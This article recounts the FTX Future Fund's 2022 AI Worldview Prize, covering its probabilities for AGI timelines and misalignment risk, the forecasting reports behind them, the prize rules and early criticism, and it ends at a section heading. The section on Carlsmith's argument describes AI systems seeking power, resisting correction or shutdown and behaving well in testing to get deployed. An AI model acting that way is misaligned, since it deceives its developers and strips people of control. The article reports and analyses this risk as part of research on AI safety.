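# The FTX Future Fund AI Worldview Prize and its cancellation

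## What was the Future Fund, and what did it believe about AI?

The AI Worldview Prize was an essay competition about the future of artificial intelligence. The Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced it on 23 September 2022. The announcement gave the Fund's probabilities for when AI would be able to replace human workers and for whether this change would end in catastrophe, and it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for writing that would change those probabilities. Entries were due by 23 December. In November the Fund's staff resigned and FTX went bankrupt, and nobody won a prize.

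Sam Bankman-Fried, a former trader, founded FTX in 2019. His fortune was around $16 billion just before FTX collapsed, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* (2022), and he had said for years that he meant to give it away. Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some "earn to give", taking the best-paid work they can find and donating the proceeds. Many also hold that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, a view called longtermism. On that view, preventing a disaster that would end or cripple civilisation is worth a great deal of money, even if the disaster is unlikely.

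The Future Fund was the longtermist arm of Bankman-Fried's giving. It opened at the end of February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all executives at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, also contributed large sums. At the launch, the Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million within the year and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher formerly of the funder Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. He worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by September, when all five put their names to the prize.

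The Fund spent quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the middle of 2022. The staff chose 25 of these themselves, worth $73 million. Another $31 million went out through "regrantors", more than a hundred people who each had a budget, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, to spend on projects they knew about. An open call brought in over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the Fund backed 69 of them, for $27 million. The regranting and the open call were experiments in how to give away money on a large scale, and the prize was to be another.

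AI had received about $20 million by then, or 15% of the money, compared with $30 million for work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes and $34 million for effective altruism itself. Yet Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, called AI the development most likely to change humanity's course this century. They thought it could automate scientific research, push economic growth well above 10% a year and help to end poverty and disease. They also warned that people might lose control of AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, or that a few people with the best AI might take more power than anyone should have.

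The Future Fund team wrote that it was "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more of their attention, or that they were broadly right about AI but focusing on the wrong part of it. They strongly suspected that at least one of the three was true, and the best way to spend hundreds of millions of dollars depended on which.

### Credences, odds and the meaning of AGI

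The Fund stated its beliefs as credences, or subjective probabilities, which measure how confident a person is that something is true. Beckstead asked readers to treat his as fair betting odds. If a ticket pays $100 when a certain event happens, someone whose credence in the event is 20% would be about as willing to buy the ticket for $20 as to sell it at that price. A credence needs no statistics behind it, and Beckstead said plainly in the announcement that his figures did not rest on detailed published models with strong empirical support.

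Odds express a credence as a ratio, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. If a person at 1 to 4 on early AGI sees evidence that is twice as likely if AGI is coming early as if it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4, and the credence rises from 20% to 33%.

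The Fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms. Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, so that whole companies might consist of AI managers and AI workers. The Fund would consider AGI to have arrived once AI systems were changing the world as profoundly as that would. They did not have to fill every job. People might still prefer a human for emotional support, for instance, and AI that automated only science and technology would probably qualify, since the rest of the economy would follow. Beckstead also did not want readers to rely too heavily on growth figures, which might become less meaningful if events became strange enough. AI that caused human extinction would also count as AGI, whatever its effect on economic output.

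An AI system is misaligned when its objectives differ from those its makers intended. The Fund's figure for misalignment risk was the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI. The figure excluded the second of the Fund's two dangers. For example, it did not cover a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to take over the world, though the Fund would have regarded that as a disaster too.

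### The three numbers

| Proposition | Credence | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Given AGI by 2070, loss of control leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 3 to 17 |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 3 to 2 |

These were the Fund's official positions for the purposes of the contest, but according to a footnote, they were Beckstead's own probabilities, given "for the sake of definiteness", and did not necessarily match those of his colleagues or the donors. The reasons he gave were also his own. An entrant who wanted one of the largest prizes therefore had to work out how Beckstead had reached his numbers.

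### Why 15%

For misalignment risk he pointed to a single work, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of longtermist projects before FTX appeared. Carlsmith began from the observation that agents that make plans can reach almost any objective more easily with more power, whether that means money, computers or not being switched off. If people build capable planners whose objectives are slightly wrong, those planners will have a reason to gain power and resist correction. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up.

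He then split the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true. He called the systems he had in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

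| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
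| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's doubts were mostly about the third and fifth rows. On the third, he thought that machine learning gives developers poor control over a system's objectives, because they select for measured behaviour and cannot inspect the objective behind it. A system might even behave well in testing in order to get itself deployed. But systems would only need to behave acceptably in the situations they actually meet, and he found it quite possible that heavy selection against visible power-seeking would achieve that. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and that the world would by then have had warnings and strong reasons to act on them. But he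 also noted that many companies and governments would be involved, that the careful ones would be under pressure to keep up with the careless, and that international cooperation on problems such as climate change has a poor record.

Carlsmith had limited trust in the product of his probabilities. Using low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the result artificially low, because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, so he tried the argument again with three premises. He got about 5% again, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it.

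Beckstead called these estimates "pretty reasonable", though he thought the bottom line was perhaps somewhat low. His own 15% takes AGI as given, while Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Carlsmith's other five premises multiply to 7.9%. In a note of May 2022, before the prize, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first premise stayed at 65%, 10% overall corresponds to just over 15% once the systems can be built, which is almost exactly Beckstead's number. This puts Beckstead much closer to Carlsmith's later view than the headline figures suggest, although AGI in the prize's sense is a more demanding standard than an APS system, and Beckstead never said that he had done this calculation.

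### Why 20% and 60%

For the dates Beckstead had no single source. He described a blend of "intuitive models" and listed the considerations behind them.

He started with the belief that computers will eventually be able to do whatever brains do. In support, he cited another study by Carlsmith, from 2020, on how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. The belief does not imply any particular date.

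Beckstead next turned to a prior, a probability to start from before looking at the details. He thought that even a forecaster who ignored everything about how AI works should give AGI a fair chance of arriving within twenty years. He preferred the version of this prior that Tom Davidson had worked out at Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only a yearly note about the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into the field, and the news that AGI had not yet arrived.

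The simplest way to handle such a record is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and after N failures in a row it puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1 in (N + 2). After 64 failed years, AGI has a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year, and about a 20% chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. He instead based the first-year chance on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build, and settled on about 1 in 300. The chance for the next year after N failures is then 1 in (N + 300). After 64 failures, that is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% over sixteen years (1 − 363/379).

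The answer rises if the trials are something other than years. Inputs to AI research were growing fast, so counting each given percentage increase in researcher-years as a trial means expecting many more trials in the coming decade. That gave Davidson 8%, and counting growth in computing power gave 15%. He combined the three versions, gave a tenth of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI cannot be built, and arrived at 8% by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Inputs that he found nearly as plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% for the earlier date. The result depends more on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by judgement, than on the mathematical form, a beta-geometric distribution.

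The other large influence was the report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, circulated in draft in 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, one with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. According to a guide to her draft by the research group Epoch AI, she started with the one general intelligence known to exist and estimated, in several ways, how much computation had gone into producing it. The computation that a single brain performs from birth to age 32 led her to about 10^28 operations. All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons came to about 10^41. Her estimates for training an artificial neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain ran from 10^32 to 10^37, depending on how long the network must act before its trainers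 can tell whether it is improving. Cotra gave these middle estimates 65% of the weight. For comparison, Google trained its large language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

She then estimated how quickly the field would close that gap. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two or three years, and developers to double their spending every two years until a single training run cost 1% of the largest country's output. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

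In 2026, Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of this had held up well. Progress did come from more and more computation, and Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were close. She was wrong about algorithmic progress, which she said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition and assumed gains of around 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. A recalculation of a later version of the model with measured growth rates put AGI in 2030. The error in Beckstead's best quantitative source therefore biased its forecast towards dates that were too late.

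Beckstead took a similar view from Cotra of how much computation AGI might need, which he summed up as "I dunno, log uniform distribution" from the brain's own computation to a few factors of ten below evolution's. A log-uniform distribution gives each factor of ten the same probability. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades but was less sure about the decades after that, when chips might be nearly as good as they will ever be. He thought that if AGI had not arrived by the time progress ran into such limits, it might well never arrive. He therefore gave more probability to the earlier decades of the century than to the later ones.

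He had one more reason, which kept his estimates lower. Deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five or ten years, but no positive argument for such short timelines had moved him "dramatically away" from his other models. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. Beckstead mentioned this change but did not follow her.

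### The trapezoid

Beckstead also wrote that a plot of his probability of AGI arriving in each year from 2022 to 2100 would be "roughly trapezoidal", about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail after 2100. This description is enough to check whether his two dates are consistent.

Call the probability per year at the end of the century a, so that it begins at 2a, and let it fall in a straight line. From the announcement to 1 January 2100 is 77.3 years. The area under the line is the average height, 1.5a, multiplied by 77.3, and it has to equal 60%. So a is about 0.52% a year, and the line starts at 1.04%. By January 2043 it has come down to 0.90%. Over those first 20.3 years it averages just under 0.97% a year, which adds up to 19.6%. Beckstead's published figure was 20%, so the two dates and the shape agree. (An even spread over the century would have given less than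 16%.)

The same line implies probabilities that Beckstead did not publish: a 5% chance of AGI within five years of the announcement, 10% within ten years, 41% by 2070, and 50% by about 2082. The 2070 figure means that his overall probability of AGI by that date followed by a catastrophic loss of control was about 6%.

| | Before 2030 | By end of 2036 | Before 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
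| Davidson, AGI, prior only | | 8% | | | 20% |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 8% | | 47% | | 78% |
| Carlsmith, APS systems | | | | 65% | |
| Beckstead's trapezoid, AGI | 7% | 14% | 26% | 41% | 60% |

The milestones in the table are not identical, but they are similar enough to compare the forecasts. Beckstead's probabilities were well above Davidson's, as expected, because Davidson deliberately ignored all evidence about how AI was actually progressing. Beckstead's were level with Cotra's up to 2030 but much lower after that. His probability of AGI by 2050 was little more than half her probability of transformative AI by then.

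The reasons he offered do not fully explain the gap. He suggested that the trapezoid arises because the inputs to AI grow exponentially, and multiplying them by a given factor always adds the same amount to the chance of success. If computation grows by a fixed factor every year, each year covers the same share of the log-uniform range and has the same probability, so the line is flat. If growth gradually slows, the line slopes down. This explains the line's shape. But suppose the range covers ten factors of ten, with a 10% probability for each. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the growth implied by Cotra's model at about 3.6-fold a year, combining price, spending and algorithms. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes less than two years, so each year after training runs entered the range would have a probability between 5% and 6%, while Beckstead's line starts at 1.04%.

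Growth that fast could not have lasted the century, and he had put 40% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, because data or hardware might run short, technology might stagnate, or the problem might be hard in ways he had not thought of. Even so, the line is a good deal more cautious than his stated inputs explain. He more or less conceded this when he wrote that he stood by the distribution more than by its "microfoundation". Correcting an input might therefore not be enough to move his 20%, which rested partly on his general distrust of arguments for early dates.

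The sources for all three numbers were also connected to one another and to Beckstead. Carlsmith, Davidson and Cotra wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's former employer, and drew on one another's work. Beckstead had helped bring about the research behind the assumptions he invited the public to test. Carlsmith thanked him for guidance and support throughout his investigation, and Davidson thanked him for prompting his. Beckstead said he cited Open Philanthropy so heavily because he thought its work was very good and because he knew it well.

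## What did the prize pay for, and who was to judge?

Beckstead's three numbers rested largely on work by a small circle of people who knew one another, and the first purpose of the prize was to get outsiders to look for mistakes. Beckstead and colleagues thought too few people had examined the judgement calls that steered hundreds of millions of dollars. They had also heard critics argue that speculation about AGI was foolish and that experts could easily explain why but could not be bothered to. A $1.5 million prize would help show whether such experts existed.

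The second purpose was to find out whether large prizes are a good way to give money away. In June the Future Fund (2022) had named prizes among the methods it wanted to test before the end of the year, and the staff had already drafted a few. By then they were pleased with the regrantors, who had mostly found projects that the staff would not have heard of. They were less keen on the open call, which had taken so much of their time that they thought their other work produced more than twice as much value per hour. Most of the applications that interested them had also come from people already working on these problems or involved in effective altruism. A prize might avoid both difficulties, since entrants do the work before the funder pays anything, and a large enough sum might attract people outside those groups. The Fund would count valuable knowledge from the prize as strong evidence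 for giving money this way, and might count a failure as evidence against it, depending on how the prize failed.

The Fund had been considering this prize for some months. In forum comments from around May 2022, Beckstead wrote that he had rough figures in mind for the size of different existential risks when he assessed grants, but that the Fund had no standard, carefully explained estimates. The staff had thought about publishing some of these figures and paying for analysis that changed them.

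The prizes were unusually large for essays. A weekly forum digest supported by the research organisation Rethink Priorities listed this one alongside several others, including $5,000 for estimating the value of certain careers and $13,000 for helping another organisation choose its grants. The Future Fund's top prize was as much as it had given Lionel Levine, a Cornell professor, to work on alignment theory with his students and collaborators. Even the $50,000 prizes were larger than 119 of the Fund's first 262 grants and investments.

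### The schedule

| Prize | What would win it |
|---|---|
| $1.5 million | Moving misalignment risk below 3% or above 75%, or AGI by 2043 below 3% or above 75% |
| $500,000 | Moving misalignment risk from 15% to 7% or 35%, AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% or 45%, or AGI by 2100 from 60% to 30% |
| $200,000 | A new canonical reference on any of the three questions |
| $200,000 | The canonical critique of the Fund's position on any of them |
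| $50,000 | Each of the three analyses that most informed the Fund |
| $15,000 | Each of the next three to ten most promising entries |

The Fund could also pay sums in between for changes that fell between two thresholds.

The Fund promised a minimum number of awards only for its two smallest prizes, three of $50,000 and three of $15,000, totaling $195,000. It said it might give fewer of these if somebody won a larger prize. If it had paid the highest prize on each of the three questions, those alone would have cost $3.5 million, about eighteen times the minimum.

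The Fund paid only for large changes because it thought they would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognise. It set no upper threshold for AGI by 2100, so someone who convinced the Fund that AGI was almost certain by then, but left its estimate for 2043 near 20%, would have won neither $500,000 nor $1.5 million.

The Fund acknowledged in a footnote that a prize for changing its mind rewards people for disagreeing with it. It offered the $200,000 reference prize as a partial remedy, because an entrant who agreed with the Fund could win it. Earlier works such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith would have qualified, but a slight improvement on one of them would not. The Fund's examples were long, but it said it would rather pay for something brief and persuasive. A reader proposed also paying for work that made the Fund's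 existing views more secure. Beckstead replied that this would complicate the contest, and that seeing the best arguments for very different views would do the most to make his own more robust.

### How much evidence would it take?

Because evidence multiplies the odds, moving from 15% to 3% requires much stronger evidence than moving from 15% to 35%, even though the first is a change of 12 percentage points and the second is a change of 20.

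A misalignment risk of 15% is odds of 3 to 17, or 0.176, which is about 5.7 times the odds for a 3% risk (3 to 97, or 0.031). To lower Beckstead's estimate from 15% to 3%, an entry would have to present evidence about 5.7 times as likely to turn up if AGI would not end in catastrophe as if it would. The same calculation for every threshold gives the following.

| Question and starting credence | New credence | Strength of evidence needed |
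|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, 15% | 7% | 2.3 to 1 against |
| | 35% | 3.1 to 1 in favour |
| | 3% | 5.7 to 1 against |
| | 75% | 17 to 1 in favour |
| AGI by 2043, 20% | 10% | 2.3 to 1 against |
| | 45% | 3.3 to 1 in favour |
| | 3% | 8.1 to 1 against |
| | 75% | 12 to 1 in favour |
| AGI by 2100, 60% | 30% | 3.5 to 1 against |

The $500,000 prizes look surprisingly attainable on this measure. Evidence of 2.3 to 1 is modest, about as informative as a positive result from a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 39% of healthy ones. Two independent entries, each with evidence of 2.4 to 1, would have lowered the estimated misalignment risk from 15% to just under 7%, and then to just under 3%. The Fund could divide a prize among entries that crossed a threshold only in combination.

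On both questions with thresholds in each direction, lowering the Fund's probability estimate took weaker evidence than raising it. The gap was widest for the top prize on misalignment risk, where someone arguing for a higher risk needed evidence three times as strong as someone arguing for a lower one to win the same $1.5 million.

Beckstead had said that he would probably change his number if someone showed that the probabilities of the premises in Carlsmith's argument should be much higher or lower. Five premises remain once AGI is taken as given, and the risk is the product of their probabilities. An optimist could bring 15% down to 7% by cutting one premise's probability to slightly less than half its value, or down to 3% by cutting two to about 45% of their values. A pessimist who wanted to reach 75% would have to raise all five to an average of about 94%, and Carlsmith had put two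 of them at 40%. Entrants could also replace Carlsmith's premises altogether. Beckstead told one commenter that he would welcome a different set of propositions, with probabilities attached, that led to a conclusion about the risk.

### Could the Fund expect to pay the top prize?

Beckstead could also have assigned only a limited probability to anyone winning the top prize for pessimists. If his credences were coherent, he could not have expected the entries to move his 15% in a particular direction on average. If he had expected them to raise it, he would already have had a reason to raise it. His credence before reading the entries therefore had to equal the average of the credences he might hold afterward, each weighted by its probability.

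Suppose he gives a probability q to ever reaching 75%. In all other cases his credence can fall no lower than zero, so the average is at least 0.75q. That average has to be 15%, so q is at most 15/75, or 20%. (If he might reach 75% and later change his mind again, the same calculation applies at the moment he first gets there.)

This limit is generous because it covers everything Beckstead might read or see for the rest of his life, while the contest lasted three months. It also assumes that he became certain there was no risk whenever he did not reach 75%. If he instead expected to end up at 10% on average in those cases, the chance of reaching 75% would be about 8%.

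So the Fund was offering $1.5 million for an event that Beckstead could coherently think had at most a 20% chance of happening. The expected cost of that offer was at most $300,000 and probably far less. Even with excellent entries and fair judges, the most likely result was that nobody would move him to 75%, and that would have been little evidence about whether he was open to persuasion. An entrant who was sure of disaster could reasonably have rated her chances higher, because she would have expected the evidence to favour her side, but she would still have had to convince someone who thought she was probably wrong.

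The corresponding limit for AGI by 2043 is 20/75, or 27%. The limits on downward moves are much looser. Beckstead could have given up to an 88% chance (85/97) to his misalignment risk falling to 3% at some point, because a likely small fall can be balanced by an unlikely large rise. He could therefore consistently think it quite likely that he was too worried, but not that he was probably far too complacent.

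Beckstead said that the Fund was "very unsure" how likely it was that essays written in one autumn would win, and pointed readers to bets on the question at Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. One of the Fund's regrantors had put $1 million of the Fund's money into Manifold.

### What exactly was in dispute?

In the comments under the announcement, Beckstead also clarified several points about the three propositions. The two about when AGI would arrive were unconditional, so an entrant could argue that war or government policy would delay it. Because no one could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct, he agreed that readers should imagine the announcement's bets roughly as an observer outside the world would make them.

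In his answers on misalignment risk, Beckstead defined catastrophe broadly. One reader described a future that seems wonderful by today's standards but has 1% or less of the value humanity could have achieved, because AGI has locked it in. Beckstead counted this as a misalignment catastrophe, so his 15% included some futures in which nobody dies and most people would be delighted to live. He did not count a future that goes badly because AGI faithfully serves someone with mistaken values, such as a person who gives no weight to animal suffering, though he thought such a future would matter greatly.

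Another reader asked about a person who uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity. Beckstead would not have called that AGI. He probably would have used the term for an AI that decided to wipe out humanity and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet do most human jobs.

### Who decided?

Nobody could wait until 2043 to see which entrant was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, faced the same problem that autumn in a $20,000 tournament, also paid for by the Future Fund. The tournament rewarded accuracy on forecasts one and three years ahead, but good analysis on forecasts 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The Worldview Prize had no short-term questions, so all its prize money depended on the judges' opinion of the arguments.

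The Fund itself was the main judge. It judged the entries to improve its own probabilities, on which its grants depended, and did not claim that its opinions should carry authority with anyone else. The Fund had final discretion over all prizes, and entrants could not appeal. It would not explain why an entry had failed to win.

The staff also did not promise to read every entry. They planned to rely partly on other researchers and people they trusted to pick out entries that deserved serious attention, and they would not explain those choices either. According to the announcement, the winner of a large prize would probably publish an argument that attracted a lot of praise or a recommendation from someone the Fund trusted. The staff would then study it, probably talk to the author, and change their minds. An unknown writer therefore had to impress the Fund's acquaintances or the forum's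 readers before having a chance to persuade the staff.

The prize had no separate score for quality. When a reader asked how much soundness and plausibility would count, Beckstead answered that they would affect how far his probabilities moved. A brilliant essay that didn't change any of the three probabilities could still win $200,000 as a reference or critique, but not $500,000.

The Fund advised entrants on what might persuade it. It liked arguments in the style of analytic philosophy, in which the conclusion follows from stated premises and the author examines each premise in turn. It also liked explicit probabilities and a fair account of the opposing view, and it disliked appeals to authority. The Fund said that a small group of technical experts who reached very different conclusions might be quite persuasive, especially if they were used to thinking in probabilities and could explain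 what was wrong with the best existing arguments. Several people had already reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Beckstead said that none of their reviews would have won a large prize, though he had found them helpful to varying degrees.

### The second jury

The Fund saw that entrants might distrust it, because it had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and might not want to hear that it was mistaken. It therefore asked Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that nobody had shown superforecasters to be better than others at forecasting the distant future, but wanted them as a "lay jury" of intelligent, impartial people who were good at judging how confident to be.

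The panel would work independently and look for entrants who had won nothing from the Fund but would have won if the superforecasters had run the contest, for example because an entry had changed the panel's own credences enough. For the $500,000 and $1.5 million prizes, the panel could recommend one such entrant on each of the three questions, and the Fund promised each recommended entrant at least $200,000. For the prizes of $200,000 and below, the Fund would add prizes on the panel's recommendation.

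Despite these powers, the panel could not award the large prizes. A sceptic who persuaded the superforecasters, but not the Fund, that misalignment risk was below 3% could count on $200,000, but she would have received $1.5 million if she had persuaded Beckstead. An ambitious entrant therefore still had a strong reason to write for Beckstead, even if she thought the panel would be fairer.

The panel would also see only some of the entries, chosen from those that had many votes on the forums or that someone had nominated. This weakened the panel as a check on the Fund's verdicts, because the superforecasters might never see an essay that forum readers disliked or missed.

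### Entering the contest

Only original work published after the announcement could win. Authors could post it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, or on two related sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. If they published elsewhere, they could send the Fund a form, and the Fund would post a link on the Effective Altruism Forum. The organisers and FTX Foundation employees could not win, and entrants under 18 needed a parent's consent.

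Beckstead let people submit multiple entries on different topics. An argument could run over several posts if a final one linked to the rest and served as the official entry. Posting early brought no formal advantage, though he thought answering critics in the comments could make a case more convincing. Co-authors would share a prize equally unless they said otherwise. If one person's research moved several of the probabilities, the Fund could choose to pay only the largest prize rather than the sum.

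A separate rule dealt with information hazards, true information that could do harm if it spread. The Fund would give nothing to an analysis that it thought the world would be better off without, even if it was excellent and moved the probabilities a long way. It particularly did not want anyone to publish concrete proposals for building AGI. Worried authors could ask the forum's moderators to look at a draft, and those who felt strongly that their work should stay private could submit it through a confidential form. However, a private entry could not collect the votes and comments that would bring a public one to the judges' attention.

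The Fund kept the right to change any of the rules until 7 October, two weeks after the announcement. During that time, Beckstead asked readers to imagine that the contest had failed to change the Fund's mind and to say what it should have done differently. The Fund probably added the form for work published elsewhere in response, since several early commenters had complained that they could enter only through the forums. The superforecaster panel was part of the plan by 6 October, when EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), the page that collected entries, described the prize as open to work that informed either the Fund or the panel. After 7 October, the Fund could only clarify conditions that were unclear or had "wacky unintended results".

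## What did the first readers object to?

On the evening after the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to complete a sentence saying that the Fund would not get entries that changed its mind, but would have got them "if only they had" done something differently. He suggested endings such as offering more money, allowing more time, choosing other judges or explaining his views better. He particularly wanted to hear from people who would compete themselves if he changed something. The announcement eventually drew 124 comments on the EA Forum, and many of the best answer this request.

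### Not knowing what would change his mind

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the answer that got the most votes. He had started to write a case that the risk from AI was high, but got stuck because he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs that would change Beckstead's conclusion if they changed. Beckstead had probably read the same arguments. If the two still disagreed, some other belief was responsible, and Habryka could not argue against it without knowing what it was.

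Beckstead replied by pointing to Carlsmith's premises again. Entrants therefore knew which premises to challenge on misalignment risk, but not which arguments about them he had already heard and rejected. They had less to go on for the dates. Beckstead had described a blend of intuitions, and his 20% was lower than his stated inputs would suggest, so entrants could not refute whatever unwritten premises lay behind it.

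Zach Stein-Perlman had the same difficulty as Habryka, although he thought there were decisive reasons to expect AGI sooner and rate the danger higher. Michael St. Jules asked him why he needed the cruxes if his reasons were decisive. Stein-Perlman answered that he could write the essay with a lot of work, but it would mostly point to other people's arguments. Beckstead probably knew them already, so the essay would also have to guess why each one hadn't persuaded him and respond to each guess.

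Yonatan Cale thought that changing Beckstead's mind would take a conversation. He worried that every entrant would attack arguments the Fund did not hold, and that the Fund would then take its unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right. Cale, who thought humanity was almost certainly doomed, offered to pay up to $100 to anyone who moved him to the Fund's more hopeful views, and he invited people to argue with him in the comments or by voice message. Nathan Young suggested that the Fund fly in everyone who won more than $5,000 and give them an hour to shift its credences by the same amount again, for a second payment equal to the first. The Fund did expect to talk to promising entrants, but only after they had written something that caught its attention.

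Guy Raveh objected to paying so much to change one person's views when the Fund could have rewarded work that persuaded many people. He asked whether Beckstead personally controlled the Fund's money and, if not, why entrants were not trying to convince all its managers and trustees. Beckstead did not reply to him. Beckstead was the chief executive, and a funder that wants to spend better has good reason to care about the beliefs of the person in charge. But the probabilities were his alone, so the Fund could have paid $1.5 million for an essay that did not persuade his four co-signatories.

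Beckstead also asked whether anything already in print should have moved him past a threshold. Stein-Perlman said that *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay about what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power, justified at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2043. Greg Colbourn suspected that Beckstead had all the information he needed but was reluctant to accept a frightening number, partly because predictions of doom are awkward for a prestigious charity. Colbourn may have been right, but his suspicion gave Beckstead nothing to evaluate. A sceptic could just as easily have said that Beckstead's social circle made him too worried, and Carlsmith had warned that most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried.

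### The reviews that had not moved him

The blogger nostalgebraist asked why existing expert criticism had made so little difference. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of several reports that Beckstead cited, and nostalgebraist thought many of the reviewers had disagreed strongly with the reports. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he believed more strongly than before that this could be the most important century in history.

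Three reviews dealt with Davidson's prior for when AGI would arrive. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought his estimate, which they quoted as 7.3%, was far more precise than the vague question and subjective inputs justified. They preferred a wider range and raised the possibility that this kind of evidence doesn't support any precise probability. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, was also uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. The economist Robin Hanson feared the method left out important details, and he trusted it least for the earliest dates.

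Davidson also wrote a report on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Of the five reviewers who read the final version, two found little to dispute, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who by then worked for the Future Fund. The other three were academic economists: Ben Jones thought such growth by 2100 very unlikely, Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero, and Paul Gaggl agreed that it could happen but doubted that it would last. The reviews of Cotra's report were milder.

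Before spending time on the contest, nostalgebraist argued, experts needed some evidence that the Fund could be persuaded, such as an earlier review that had changed a staff member's mind. They also needed to know why the earlier reviews had failed. Experts who thought the subject silly were especially unlikely to enter, because they disagreed with the Fund about so much that an entry would take them more work and have less chance of winning. The contest would therefore tend to attract people who already thought much as Beckstead did.

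Davidson disputed this account of the reviews. He had published a response to each one, and he asked what further explanation nostalgebraist wanted. He said the passages from Hájek, Strasser and Halpern were about precision and gave no reason to think his estimate was too high or too low. Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to answer the question. Davidson accepted that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but Jones had praised the report as balanced and clear. Davidson found the reviews reassuring because they suggested that he had not missed any large consideration, even though some experts still disagreed with him.

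He was largely right that the quoted passages gave little reason to change Beckstead's numbers. An objection to false precision is no reason to lower an estimate from 20% to 10%. The economists could also have been right about growth without changing any of the three probabilities, because AI that did every job for $25 an hour would count as AGI even if the economy then grew slowly.

Hanson's objection was more serious, and Davidson's comment did not address it. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year and a little less likely in each year after that. If the true chance is instead low at first and peaks decades later, the model will be most wrong about the early years. Beckstead used the model for those years, to justify starting with a substantial chance of AGI within two decades. An entrant could have used this to make a good case for later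 dates. Nostalgebraist's prediction about who would bother to enter did not depend on who had read the reviews correctly.

### Too little time, and the wrong readers

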